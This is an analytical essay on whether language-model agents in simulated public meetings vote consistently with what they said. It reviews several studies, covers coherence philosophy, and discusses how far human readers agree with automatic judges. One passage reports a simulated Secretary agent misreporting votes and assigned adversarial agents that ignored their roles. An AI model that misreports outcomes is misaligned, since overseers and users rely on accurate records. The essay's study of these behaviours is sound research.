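# Do simulated agents vote as they spoke? Consistency between an agent's statements and its vote, and how it is judged

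## What it means for a simulated agent to vote as it spoke

Researchers use language models to simulate groups that debate and then vote, such as school boards, councils and courts. One check is whether each simulated member votes in line with what it said earlier in the meeting. In an invented example, a school board debates a motion to bring its youngest pupils back into classrooms after months of remote teaching. One simulated member, Tolland, says that remote lessons are failing five-year-olds, points out that neighbouring districts reopened without trouble, and asks for the earliest workable date. The others discuss bus routes, and then Tolland votes against the motion.

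Every line of that transcript would look normal on its own. The trouble appears only when a reader puts the speech beside the vote.

Tolland is a simulated agent: a language model that researchers have instructed, or trained on transcripts, to speak and act as one participant. When we say that it "argues" or "votes", we mean that the model produces text and the simulation records some of that text as a vote. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, built such agents from recordings of public meetings, mainly to make "what-if" studies possible. A simulated council can hold the same meeting twice with different agendas or different rules about who may speak, which a real council cannot do. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, describe a larger ambition, which they call the substitution thesis: if agents can emulate people, they might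 replace human participants in social research. Studies of deliberation need some link between what is said and how the agents vote. If Tolland's vote has nothing to do with what anyone said, giving each member five more minutes to speak won't show how longer debates change decisions.

A stance is the position a speaker takes for or against a proposal. Tolland never says "I support the motion", so its stance is implicit, and a reader has to infer it from the complaint about remote lessons and the question about dates. Stance-vote consistency is the share of recorded votes that fit what the same speaker said earlier. To decide whether a vote fits, Merrill and Srivastava relied mostly on an automatic judge, a language model that labels transcripts in place of human readers.

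The share of votes judged consistent depends on how researchers count the unclear ones. Suppose a judge reads ten votes and finds six that fit the agent's statements, two that conflict with them, and two that are unclear. Consistency is 60% if researchers count the unclear votes as inconsistent, 75% if they drop them, and 80% if they count them as consistent.

### What the measure leaves out

Stance-vote consistency is easy to confuse with other properties of a good simulation, and an agent can have any of them without the others.

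Persona fidelity is how closely an agent's speech resembles that of the person it simulates. Merrill and Srivastava measure it partly with classifiers they trained to tell one speaker's utterances from everyone else's. The simulated Tolland could satisfy such a classifier by using the real Tolland's pet phrases and still vote against its own argument, because the classifier's input doesn't include the vote. An agent that says "I support the motion" in the language of a press release and then votes yes is consistent, even though it sounds nothing like her.

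Persona consistency is whether an agent keeps resembling its persona over the course of a simulation. Merrill and Srivastava compare the first tenth of a simulation with the final tenth. An agent might keep Tolland's voice to the end and still vote against the position it had stated, or lose her voice in the second hour and still hold its position throughout.

The same researchers also tested how realistic the simulation seemed to readers. They showed crowdworkers two four-turn excerpts side by side, one real and one simulated, and asked them to pick the human one. Four turns will seldom contain both a member's argument and her vote, so a reader could find every excerpt convincing and never see that her vote contradicted her argument.

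Whether an agent's vote matches its speech is also separate from whether it matches the historical vote. Suppose the real Tolland spoke against reopening and voted no. The simulated "no" is then correct, even though it contradicts the simulated speech. An agent that argued for reopening and voted yes would be consistent but wrong about her. Someone who only wanted to forecast the tally might prefer the agent that contradicted itself. That agent is nearly useless for studying how debate shapes votes, because nobody can trace how it reached the correct vote.

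### Two conceptions of coherence

An agent that votes as it spoke shows one kind of behavioural coherence, the property that an agent's statements, responses and decisions are consistent with one another. Researchers have used the term in two rather different senses.

Merrill and Srivastava consider a vote coherent if it does not conflict with what the same speaker said in the meeting. They instruct human readers to accept a vote when the earlier statements "support or are compatible with" it. This standard covers only the record of one meeting, not why the agent holds its position or whether the position suits the character. If the researchers' prompt describes Tolland as a champion of early reopening, but in the simulation Tolland speaks against reopening and votes no, the vote still passes. An agent that just repeats the last speaker's position also passes if its vote matches what it said.

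Mooney and colleagues apply a stricter test. They survey each agent alone, before any conversation, to derive what they call a latent profile. In their case study, the profile consists of a preference on the topic, from 1 to 5, and a score for openness to changing one's mind. They then use established models of human behaviour to work out how agents with those profiles should behave. Two agents with opposite preferences and little openness should end up disagreeing. If they agree warmly, Mooney and colleagues call that an inconsistency, even if the conversation reads naturally. They measure the level of agreement between two agents in conversation rather than a vote, but the idea extends fairly easily to a board. If Tolland's survey beforehand shows a preference of 5 and low openness, Tolland should vote yes.

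A test against a profile catches the champion of reopening who speaks and votes against it, at least if the survey recorded that support. It misses an agent that scores 5 in the survey, argues against the motion and then votes yes, because the vote fits the profile and only a check of the speech would reveal the inconsistency. It also doesn't detect a profile that is nothing like the real person's. And because Mooney and colleagues look for patterns across many pairs to reduce noise from individual quirks, one erratic agent can go unnoticed when the average looks sensible.

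Judging an agent against expected behaviour can also wrongly mark it as inconsistent. The expected behaviour comes from theories about people, and if a theory is wrong or holds only on average, an agent does not contradict itself by departing from it. The first conception needs no such theory, only a reading of what the agent said.

Mooney and colleagues describe the profile as the agent's internal state, but some caution seems right because a survey answer is more text from the same model. The survey is still useful because it provides text from before a conversational partner could influence the agent. Both conceptions compare words with later behaviour, but they differ in which words they use and how close a link they expect.

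### Mismatches that are not faults, and matches that mean little

Tolland's "no" looked like a failure, but several ordinary explanations would make it reasonable.

The agent may have been open to argument and changed its position between the speech and the vote, perhaps after hearing a report on staff illness. Merrill and Srivastava allow for this in their action tags, which label what an utterance does. Their tags for the school board include "persuaded", with the sample sentence "I'm now convinced."

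The motion may also have changed. For example, a colleague might amend it to start in two weeks, so that a member who wanted a spring return now opposes it. Even without an amendment, a motion can combine several issues. Merrill and Srivastava's agenda for their simulated school board puts mask and safety guidelines and the return of the youngest pupils into a single decision. A member who wants the children back but finds the guidelines too weak has to vote against something she argued for.

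A member may also have procedural reasons to vote against a proposal she supports. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the manual that many American boards follow, only a member who voted with the winning side may move to reconsider a decision. A supporter who expects the motion to fail may therefore vote no so that she can move to reconsider it later. Another may vote no because she wants more information first, though she would support the same proposal next month.

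Finally, the speech may have been insincere. Tolland might have argued for reopening to please the parents in the room while already intending to vote no. The speech and vote then conflict, even though the agent's aim never changed. This is a defect in the simulation only if the real Tolland would not have done the same.

The evidence for most of these explanations is in a turn between the speech and the vote, in the wording of the motion, or in the rules of the body. Insincerity may leave no evidence in the public record. So a judge who sees only the speech and the vote can establish that they conflict, but not yet that the agent went wrong.

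A vote can also be judged consistent when the agent's statements gave little indication of how it would vote. "Thank you, Madam Chair" is compatible with either a yes or a no. If an agent has said nothing else, a judge who applies "compatible with" generously will call it consistent whichever way it votes. Merrill and Srivastava give their human readers an "unclear" option for cases where the earlier turns offer too little evidence. This helps, but "compatible" and "unclear" are hard to tell apart.

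Matches between statements and votes also mean little when an agent supports everything. The simulated school board has four votes on its agenda, the last of them to adjourn. One agent praises every proposal and votes yes four times, for a score of 100%. Another argues closely about each item, changes its mind on one after hearing the staff, and votes accordingly. If the judge compares that vote only with the earlier argument, the second agent scores 75%, even though it did more of the deliberating that the board exists to do. There is some evidence that models behave like the first agent, since Mooney and colleagues found that their agents drifted toward agreement whatever their profiles. The vote to adjourn also inflates scores slightly, because hardly anyone argues against adjourning.

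### Why votes should follow words at all

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a speaker's words should constrain what the speaker does next. Philosophers have examined this assumption by starting either from what people say to each other or from what they intend.

Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, treats a dialogue as an exchange in which two parties take on commitments to propositions and give them up. His joint work with Erik Krabbe became the book *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, takes up the book's hardest question, which is when a speaker may withdraw a commitment. Promises plainly bind the speaker, but Krabbe holds that all speech acts do so to some extent, because some later behaviour will fit what was said better than other behaviour would. His example is a host who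 learns that a guest would like endive, says he doesn't care, and serves rutabaga.

If people withdrew their statements freely, nobody could build an argument on what the other side had granted. Yet a discussion that aims to settle a dispute can succeed only if somebody gives up either the claim or the doubt about it. Someone who never retracts, even against cogent arguments, "would hardly qualify as a reasonable discussant." Krabbe would allow retraction but attach consequences to it, with different rules for different kinds of dialogue and commitment. He expects the rules to be fairly permissive in deliberation, which is roughly what a school board does.

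He distinguishes an assertion, which the speaker must defend on demand, from a mere concession, which only gives the other side permission to use the statement. Tolland makes an assertion when it claims that remote lessons are failing. If it merely grants a colleague's point that the classrooms have good ventilation, it does not have to defend that point, and the remark is weak evidence that Tolland favours reopening. A judge who treats every concession as support will report conflicts between statements and votes that do not exist.

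Krabbe also separates light-side commitments, which speakers take on openly in the dialogue, from dark-side commitments, which others can only guess from a speaker's background and behaviour and which the speaker may not be aware of. This distinction corresponds fairly well to the two conceptions of coherence. Merrill and Srivastava hold an agent to its light-side commitments, while Mooney and colleagues use surveys to try to uncover something like its dark-side commitments and hold it to those.

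On Krabbe's account, a speaker needs no justification for retracting an assertion, since the speaker is giving way. But if Tolland withdraws the claim that neighbouring districts reopened safely, it also loses the other premises it combined with that claim in the same argument, and any reasons it gave for the claim. In the opening example, Tolland was permitted to end up at "no", but it was at fault for voting that way without having withdrawn any of its case for reopening.

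The other direction starts from intention, which the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats as part of larger, unfinished plans. In a later paper, *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he summarises and extends this theory, arguing that an intention is a commitment to act, not just a combination of wanting and believing. In his example, he has settled on a flight home on Sunday, so he must work out how to reach the airport, and he can rule out any option that clashes with seeing a friend that afternoon. When the time comes, the intention will normally control what he does. People need such commitments because they have limited time to deliberate and must coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. Plans must therefore be consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs, and the planner must fill in the means as they become necessary.

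This account can easily be extended to make coherence a condition of being a decision-maker at all. If an intention is whatever plays this part in later thought and conduct, then a sentence that plays no part in them does not express an intention. Suppose Tolland says "I'll be voting yes tonight", and the sentence makes no difference to anything Tolland does afterwards. Then Tolland has not made a decision, and has only said the kind of thing people say when they have made one. A single lapse would not show this, since Bratman says only that intentions *normally* control conduct, but a thorough disconnection between what an agent declares and what it later thinks and does would. The argument applies more strongly to a declared intention than to a speech in favour of a motion, because a member can argue for a motion before she has settled how to vote.

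A good agent can still change course, because intentions in Bratman's account are stable but not irrevocable. A planner who comes to believe that the planned act is impossible must reconsider. When the surprise is smaller, it is less clear whether to do so. Bratman imagines choosing the theatre over a concert and finding on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. Reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans, so it may be reasonable to go in, even if a fresh look would have favoured the concert. Donald Davidson, whom Bratman quotes, had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given present beliefs. On that view, a board member who learns something relevant just before the vote has no particular reason to stick to what she announced. Bratman's account gives her some reason to stick to it, and her colleagues may have made arrangements that depend on it.

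The whole approach faces a serious objection from Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, who have argued that the supposed demand for coherence is a kind of myth. On their view, people have reasons to believe and do particular things, but no further reason to make their attitudes match. If Tolland argued badly for reopening and the evidence favours staying closed, the mistake was in the speech, and voting yes to match it would be a second mistake. Bratman replies in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* that there is normally a reason to be coherent in the particular case, and that it comes from self-governance, a person's interest in directing her own life.

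That reply is much less persuasive for a simulated school-board member, which has no obvious life to direct. For people, Bratman judges a refusal to reconsider a plan by whether it came from a habit that serves them well over time, and he restricts that test to avoid a kind of rule-worship. But he conjectured that the designer of an artificial planner with limited resources might do better to drop the restriction. How firmly such an agent should hold to its plans would then be partly a design choice.

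Researchers who simulate public bodies, however, can use a weaker premise than Bratman's. Real board members make plans and rely on each other's word at least some of the time, and a simulation should reproduce this to the same degree, so the right level of consistency for a simulated board need not be 100%. This premise justifies checking agents' votes against their statements without settling whether reason requires coherence.

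## Votes in simulated public meetings

Merrill and Srivastava checked votes against statements in simulated meetings of three real bodies: the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the school board of Albemarle County in Virginia, and the Audit and Risk Committee of the Waipā District Council in New Zealand.

### From recordings to simulated meetings

Merrill and Srivastava started from public Zoom recordings. Automatic transcripts usually label speakers only by number, so a model trained on them can't learn how one member behaves from month to month. Zoom highlights the tile of whoever is speaking and prints a name on it, so the researchers' software read that name once per second and matched it to the transcribed audio. This gave them 122 transcripts and about 1.72 million words. More than half of the words came from the council and about a ninth from the court, which supplied ten hearings.

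GPT-5 then wrote a profile of each speaker from their 25 longest turns, covering the speaker's goals, tone, policy positions and firm limits. The policy positions matter for voting because they give the agent a stance before the meeting starts.

GPT-5 also gave every utterance one or more action tags. The school board's list includes "express_concern", "policy_proposal", "disagreeing" and "vote_call". When crowdworkers labelled a sample themselves, individual workers chose GPT-5's tag 68.0% of the time, and the majority choice matched it in 81.5% of cases. The tags don't record which side an utterance favours, so "express_concern" could apply to concern about reopening schools or about keeping them shut. The court's list has no tag for voting, probably because real appellate judges decide in private after the hearing.

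Merrill and Srivastava used three models whose weights are public: GPT-OSS-120B, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. They fine-tuned each one (trained it further) on the transcripts to produce a given speaker's next utterance from at most 1,024 tokens (under 800 words) of preceding talk. They did this twice, once with the tags in front of each utterance and once without. For comparison, they also ran each untuned model with and without tags, using a prompt that contained the profile, sample utterances and the meeting's topics, which made twelve settings in all.

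A simulated meeting begins with an opening line, an agenda and a list of participants, and the agents then speak in a fixed order. In the published excerpts from the board and the council, that order is alphabetical by first name. A simulated clock adds one minute for each utterance and another for every 100 words, and the meeting stops when its time runs out, even if the agents have not yet voted.

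The court's agenda has one vote, on whether to grant relief to a man who says police questioned him in custody without the required warnings. The school board has four votes, including one on the use of AI in classrooms and one on the design of a new high school centre. The council committee also has four, including one on its insurance strategy and one on adjournment.

### Results in the twelve settings

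GPT-5 was the automatic judge. Its labels matched those of individual human readers a little under three-quarters of the time, so the scores reflect some errors by the judge as well as by the agents. The table shows averages over the three bodies with their standard errors. It also shows the vote-attempt rate, which is how often a simulation tried to hold a vote when the agenda called for one.

| Model | Version | Stance-vote consistency | Vote-attempt rate |
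|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Untuned, no tags | 0.812 ± 0.157 | 0.17 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Untuned, tags | 0.889 ± 0.059 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Fine-tuned, no tags | 0.856 ± 0.077 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Fine-tuned, tags | 0.701 ± 0.196 | 0.47 ± 0.20 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Untuned, no tags | 0.653 ± 0.175 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Untuned, tags | 0.925 ± 0.043 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |
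| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Fine-tuned, no tags | 0.627 ± 0.131 | 0.30 ± 0.15 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Fine-tuned, tags | 0.740 ± 0.164 | 0.30 ± 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Untuned, no tags | 0.312 ± 0.084 | 0.16 ± 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Untuned, tags | 0.667 ± 0.092 | 0.13 ± 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Fine-tuned, no tags | 0.578 ± 0.011 | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Fine-tuned, tags | 0.589 ± 0.099 | 0.30 ± 0.15 |

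Without fine-tuning, all three models are more consistent with tags than without them. Consistency rises from 0.812 to 0.889 for GPT, from 0.653 to 0.925 for LLaMA, and from 0.312 to 0.667 for Qwen. With fine-tuning, the results are mixed. LLaMA's consistency rises from 0.627 to 0.740 with tags, Qwen's barely changes, and GPT's falls from 0.856 to 0.701. Averaged over the three models, consistency rises from 0.59 to 0.83 with tags in the untuned versions, but is nearly the same in the tuned ones (0.69 without tags, 0.68 with them).

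Merrill and Srivastava suggest that tags help agents vote in line with what they say. A tag such as "disagreeing" may help by making the position behind a vague remark clear to the agent later. But if GPT-5 also saw the tags when it judged the votes, some of the rise in consistency could come from the tags making the votes easier to judge.

Fine-tuning does not reliably make agents' votes more consistent with their stated stances. Of the six comparisons between a tuned model and its untuned counterpart, two show an improvement (GPT and Qwen without tags) and four show a decline, including all three with tags. Yet in all six, fine-tuning made the agents sound more like the people they simulate. The share of utterances that a classifier accepted as the real speaker's was 0.26–0.38 before tuning and 0.51–0.61 after. This is fairly direct evidence that persona fidelity can improve without stance-vote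 consistency improving.

The training method may explain why. Merrill and Srivastava trained each model to predict one utterance at a time and kept the checkpoint that best predicted unseen text. A model can do well at this by learning how a member phrases questions, and votes are a tiny part of the text. The training doesn't specifically reward a vote for being consistent with what the same member argued earlier in the meeting.

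Much of this is uncertain because each standard error comes from only three scores, one per body. For example, invented scores of 1.00, 0.78 and 0.32 would give roughly GPT's 0.701 ± 0.196; the paper does not break the stance-vote results down by body. If the averages are treated as independent, GPT's fall after tagging is smaller than the standard error of the difference, LLaMA's untuned rise is about one and a half times its error, and Qwen's untuned rise is nearly three times its error. Qwen's rise is the most convincing result in the table, but even that is borderline with only three bodies.

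### Too few votes to score

Meetings without a vote do not count toward the consistency score, and the untuned models rarely voted, with attempt rates from 0.09 to 0.17. LLaMA had the best consistency score in the table, 0.925, but its attempt rate was 0.10. At that rate, a school board with four votes on each agenda would attempt one vote about every two or three meetings.

Merrill and Srivastava do not state how many votes GPT-5 judged or how many meetings they simulated. The number of votes alone would not show how much evidence there is, because votes from the same meeting are not independent. If all seven board members vote on one motion, GPT-5 judges seven votes, but they all follow a single conversation and are far from seven independent tests.

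Two of LLaMA's figures also seem to conflict. In its untuned version without tags, the vote-attempt rate is 0.093 with a standard error of 0.093. The average of three rates can equal its standard error only if two of the rates are zero, so this version must have attempted its scheduled votes in just one of the three bodies. But its consistency score has an error of 0.175 across bodies, which requires scored votes in at least two. Perhaps GPT-5 also judged votes that were not on the agenda, such as one to approve the minutes. The discrepancy, which the paper doesn't explain, makes the sample size even harder to guess.

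The low rates may also have affected which votes were available to score. An untuned simulation might reach a vote mainly when nobody objects, and an agent that has agreed with everyone can easily vote consistently. Fine-tuned models attempted between two and nearly four times as many votes, and some of the extra votes may have followed real disagreement. If so, the tuned models with tags scored lower partly because their cases were harder. I would not put much weight on this explanation without the individual votes, but it means LLaMA's scores of 0.925 and 0.740 may not be directly comparable.

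In another experiment, Merrill and Srivastava put times on the agenda and told untuned agents to state the time before speaking. Vote attempts rose from 0.169 to 0.330 for GPT, from 0.093 to 0.591 for LLaMA, and from 0.156 to 0.500 for Qwen. Merrill and Srivastava report only agenda coverage, agenda order and vote attempts for these meetings. A stance-vote score would have shown whether agents still vote as they spoke when the same model votes much more often.

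### Voting without one's own words in view

The set-up could cause some of the mismatches. Before each turn, the simulation cuts the conversation to its last 1,024 tokens, so an agent that argued for a motion early in a long discussion may vote after its argument has dropped out of the text the model receives. Merrill and Srivastava describe no other memory of the meeting. The agent would then vote based on its profile and what the others said recently. If it voted against the motion, a judge who had read its earlier speech would find a contradiction.

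How often this happens depends on the length of the turns. The real board members averaged between 49 and 91 tokens per turn. At those lengths, a 1,024-token window holds between 11 and 21 turns, or one and a half to three rounds of a seven-member board. Turns in the published board excerpt are shorter, at around 20 words, so the window would hold about five rounds. A short discussion might therefore fit, but a long one, or one that returns to a subject after an interruption, would not. All three models can process far more than 1,024 tokens, but the limit was set to match the training examples.

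The paper does not test this hypothesis. A simple test would be to run the same meetings with a longer window, or to check whether most of the mismatched votes are ones whose supporting speech had already disappeared.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It used six models, most of them much newer, including GPT-6-sol and Claude-Haiku-5.5. Six agents with the profiles of Korean citizens discussed a policy question for three rounds. Before the discussion and after each round, the researchers privately asked every agent which of two positions it was closer to, and kept the answers out of the conversation.

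In some rooms, each agent began by arguing for the side it had chosen in the private survey. When the agents could see the whole transcript, between 0% and 13% of them, depending on the model, had changed sides by the end. Jang and colleagues then asked the same question about the same conversations, but removed each agent's own turns from its view, and between 16% and 61% changed sides.

The researchers also checked that the effect did not come simply from a shorter transcript. In a separate run with GPT-6-sol, they assigned the sides, and no agent left the side it had argued for. This was still true when they hid the turns of a colleague on the same side, but when they hid the agent's own turns, 47% of agents left their side.

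Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the speaker it was attributed to. When the argument was falsely labelled as the agent's own last turn, between 81% and 93% of agents switched sides. When it was labelled as another participant's, between 10% and 57% did. These agents seem to take their position largely from the statements attributed to them in the record, so leaving their words out of it could easily change their answers.

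This supports the hypothesis about *Point of Order* but doesn't establish it, because the two studies differ. Jang and colleagues removed all of an agent's turns, while Merrill and Srivastava's simulation drops the oldest turns by everyone. The Korean agents answered a private survey rather than voting publicly. Merrill and Srivastava's agents also have policy positions in their profiles, which may keep their views stable after their speeches are dropped. Jang and colleagues also don't establish why the effect occurs. The agents might be keeping to what they had said, or the models might treat a restated position as an instruction.

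### Why the realism test could not find the mismatches

Crowdworkers trying to tell real meetings from simulated ones were right 45.5% of the time according to the paper's main text and 44.5% according to its appendix, both slightly worse than guessing. Merrill and Srivastava conclude that the simulations are largely indistinguishable from real transcripts, which may be true of short excerpts.

Because the agents speak in a fixed order, a four-turn excerpt could almost never show a vote that contradicts the agent's own statements. On a simulated board of seven members, each member speaks once every seven turns, except at the opening, where the chair speaks out of order. After the opening, any four consecutive turns come from four different members, so an excerpt can include both a member's argument and its vote only if the member gives both in one turn. In the simulated court, the appellant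 answers after each judge, but four turns still include each judge at most once, and only the judges vote.

The results by model also suggest that how realistic a simulation seems to readers is largely unrelated to whether its agents vote as they spoke. Readers identified the simulation 60% of the time with GPT and 42% with Qwen, apparently because GPT's prose was too polished. Yet GPT had the higher stance-vote score in all four versions.

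Longer excerpts would help only if readers compared the votes with the speeches. Jang and colleagues had two language models rate the quality of discussion in rooms where 47% of agents changed sides and in rooms where none did. On a scale from 0 to 3, the quality of the reasons averaged 1.94 in the first group and 1.98 in the second. The rooms where nobody changed sides scored higher on respect and on responding to others. A transcript can therefore look like thoughtful deliberation even if the discussion has no effect on anyone's position.

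### Newer simulations of voting bodies

LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 date from 2024 and GPT-OSS from 2025. All three are well behind the models of late 2026, so the table is a poor guide to how a current model would vote. Researchers have since simulated several other kinds of voting body, but they mostly haven't measured how well a member's vote matches its speech.

A lot of this work simulates central-bank committees, perhaps because their decisions are public and easy to score. An early example, *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), is a five-stage simulation of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) had member agents debate options and vote, and reports 93.75% accuracy on the committee's 2023 and 2024 meetings. The largest test, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), covered 218 meetings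 from 2000 to June 2026 and correctly classified 91% of the decisions as a rise, a cut or no change.

These scores measure the committee's decision, which a simulated committee can get right however its members talked. For example, an earlier version of Kazinnik and Sinclair's work simulated the July 2025 meeting once with language-model agents and once with a statistical voting model that started from the same beliefs. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) report average rates of 4.42% and 4.38%, respectively. The statistical version involves no deliberation or persuasion, according to Hadulla (2026) in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*.

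A perfect stance-vote score would also be the wrong target for the procedure Hadulla outlines. Each agent forms a private view of the right interest rate, the agents debate for three rounds, and the chair proposes a decision. They then vote, with a penalty for dissent that depends on the member's role. An agent can therefore argue for a cut but vote with the chair to leave rates alone, just as the simulation intends. The penalty has a real counterpart, since *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) treats some disagreement in the actual committee as never showing up in its votes. A judge who compared only speech and vote would count an agent that gave way like this as inconsistent. If the private view were also recorded, researchers could tell such an agent from one that lost track of its position.

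Much of the work on legislatures tries to predict real votes. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites simulations of roll-call votes in the United States Congress and the European Parliament. Kreutner and colleagues' simulation of the European Parliament scored 0.793 on a measure where 1 is perfect. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), lawmaker agents do make statements, but the researchers generate each statement from the real lawmaker's vote. The lawmakers' positions then stay fixed while a mediator tries to summarise them. Statements should match votes in this design because they are generated from them, so a match can't count as evidence that the agents are coherent.

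*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) compares words with recorded positions more directly. Committee members reply to a colleague's message and label how far they agree with it. An outside judge then reads the reply and chooses its own label. The two labels matched in 81.8% to 92.2% of sampled replies, depending on the committee. They almost always matched when a member claimed strong agreement, but less often when the reply only leaned one way. This is a much easier test than stance-vote consistency because the label belongs to the same reply, with no discussion in between. It also concerns agreement with a colleague, which need not change the member's answer to the committee's question.

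*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The simulation polled all twelve agents every twelve turns, so their votes can be compared with their arguments throughout the deliberation. The jury failed to agree in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-4o jurors changed about one vote per run in total, whatever their instructions. Llama-4-Scout jurors changed two on average, and six when told to keep an open mind. Ersoz reports that the agents acknowledged counter-arguments without acting on them. In another jury simulation, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), the agents' early impressions were also hard to change.

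Jurors like these would probably score well on stance-vote consistency, since an agent that keeps repeating its opening position has little chance to contradict itself. A high score is therefore best read alongside the number of votes that changed. Ersoz attributes the difference between the two models to heavier safety and preference training in GPT-4o, but the experiment can't show this, because the models differ in many other ways and each condition was run only three times.

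*Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) provides the clearest example of agents that were consistent but wrong. Ricaud and Galushko ran 40 assemblies in which agents drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents and voted on it clause by clause. Half of the assemblies included an agent called the Hegemon, whose role was to oppose the others. The Hegemon voted against 94% of the clauses with one family of models, but with two other families, Mistral and Elephant, it voted for every clause in every session.

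Those two Hegemons made cooperative opening proposals and agreed with everyone in the debate, so their votes matched their statements. Checking their votes against their statements would therefore have missed their failure to play the role the researchers had assigned. Finding it requires comparing their behavior with that role, in a way similar to Mooney and colleagues' profile test.

Ricaud and Galushko also found that a Secretary agent, which was supposed to report the votes neutrally, misreported some of them. An agent could then speak and vote against a clause but be recorded as voting for it. A judge who relied on that record would wrongly conclude that the agent's vote contradicted its statements.

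## How far human readers agree with the automatic judge

To check GPT-5's labels, Merrill and Srivastava put the same kind of question to people and counted how often the answers matched.

### What the readers saw and answered

The human evaluation used 50 examples for each of four tasks. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, answered each example independently. In the stance-vote task, a worker read the decision under discussion, the recorded vote, and up to three of the speaker's earlier turns, then judged whether those turns were consistent with the vote.

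"Yes" meant that the statements supported or were compatible with the vote, "No" that they conflicted with it, and "Unclear / not sure" that they gave too little evidence to tell. A worker who read Tolland's complaint about remote lessons, followed by a vote against reopening, should have answered No. If the three turns were all about bus routes, the right answer was Unclear, even if Tolland had argued for reopening in a fourth turn that the worker never saw. Merrill and Srivastava do not explain how they chose the turns when a speaker had taken more than three.

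Before comparing the labels, Merrill and Srivastava dropped every Unclear answer. To compare GPT-5 with the majority, they also dropped examples on which the remaining answers had no unique majority, for instance when one worker answered Yes, one No and one Unclear. These rules remove the cases that readers found hardest, so the match rates cover only the votes that readers felt able to decide. Merrill and Srivastava do not say how GPT-5 scored unclear votes in the simulations, which presumably contain some too.

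They also don't report how many answers or examples they dropped. With at most 50 examples, the majority match rate of 0.714 must be five sevenths, such as 35 out of 49 or 30 out of 42. The published standard error is slightly too small for either count, so it doesn't show how many examples were kept. If 30 out of 42 is right, readers reached no majority on eight examples, and GPT-5 matched a majority on only 60% of the original 50.

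It is also unclear whether GPT-5 was given the same evidence as the workers. Merrill and Srivastava describe GPT-5 and the workers as making the same type of judgment, but they don't publish the judge's prompt or state how much of the transcript it contained. If it contained the whole meeting, it may have included an amendment or a change of mind that the workers could not see, and some mismatches would reflect this difference rather than misreading. The examples came from both real and simulated meetings, but Merrill and Srivastava don't report separate match rates for each. GPT-5 might be more or less accurate on the tidy prose of a simulation than on the half-finished sentences of a real board.

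### The match rates

The table shows how often GPT-5's label matched the workers' labels in the four tasks, with standard errors. In the responsiveness task, workers judged whether a turn addressed the question just before it. In the agenda-topic task, they picked the agenda item under discussion. In the vote-attempt task, they judged whether a vote occurred anywhere in an excerpt.

| Task | Match with individual workers | Match with the majority |
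|---|---|---|
| Stance-vote consistency | 0.728 ± 0.041 | 0.714 ± 0.062 |
| Responsiveness | 0.773 ± 0.033 | 0.800 ± 0.059 |
| Agenda topic | 0.853 ± 0.027 | 0.920 ± 0.038 |
| Vote attempt | 0.893 ± 0.023 | 0.900 ± 0.042 |

Stance-vote consistency has the lowest rate in both columns and is clearly below agenda topic. The majority rates for the two differ by 0.206, nearly three times the standard error of about 0.073, if the two samples are independent. For individual workers the difference is 0.125, about two and a half times its standard error.

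The difference from responsiveness is much less certain. The gap is 0.086 for majorities, about equal to its standard error, and 0.045 for individual workers, slightly less than its standard error. Another 50 examples could easily reverse the order. Merrill and Srivastava expected lower agreement on stance and votes because readers often have to infer a position. The data fit that explanation but don't show that judging a vote is harder than judging a reply.

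Stance-vote consistency is also the only task in which the majority rate is lower than the individual rate. The drop of 0.014 is far too small to interpret, though it is a little surprising that combining three readers brought no gain. The 95% interval for the majority rate runs from about 0.59 to 0.84, so GPT-5 may disagree with the majority on anywhere from one vote in six to two in five.

A judge's match rate also needs to be compared with how often people agree with each other. In *LUNAR*, a benchmark for personalised language models (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), two annotators gave identical ratings to sampled user queries 85.4% of the time, and the automatic evaluator matched the human ratings 81.5% of the time. The evaluator therefore agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with each other. Merrill and Srivastava don't report how often workers agreed with each other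 on the stance-vote task. A judge that matches workers on 73% of votes is doing about as well as it can if two workers agree on 75%, but badly if they agree on 95%.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

Two raters who answer at random, without reading the transcript, will still agree some of the time. If each answers Yes to half of the votes, they agree on 50% on average. If each answers Yes to 80%, they agree on 68%, because both answer Yes on 64% and both answer No on 4%. A match rate of 71.4% is well above chance agreement in the first case but only slightly above it in the second.

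Chance-corrected agreement measures how far two raters get beyond this baseline. The usual coefficient is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the rate at which the raters would agree if they labelled independently, each with their usual share of Yes answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the expected rate, and negative for agreement below that rate. If GPT-5 and the readers both answer Yes half the time, a match rate of 0.714 gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.43. If both answer Yes 80% of the time, the same match rate gives (0.714 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.11.

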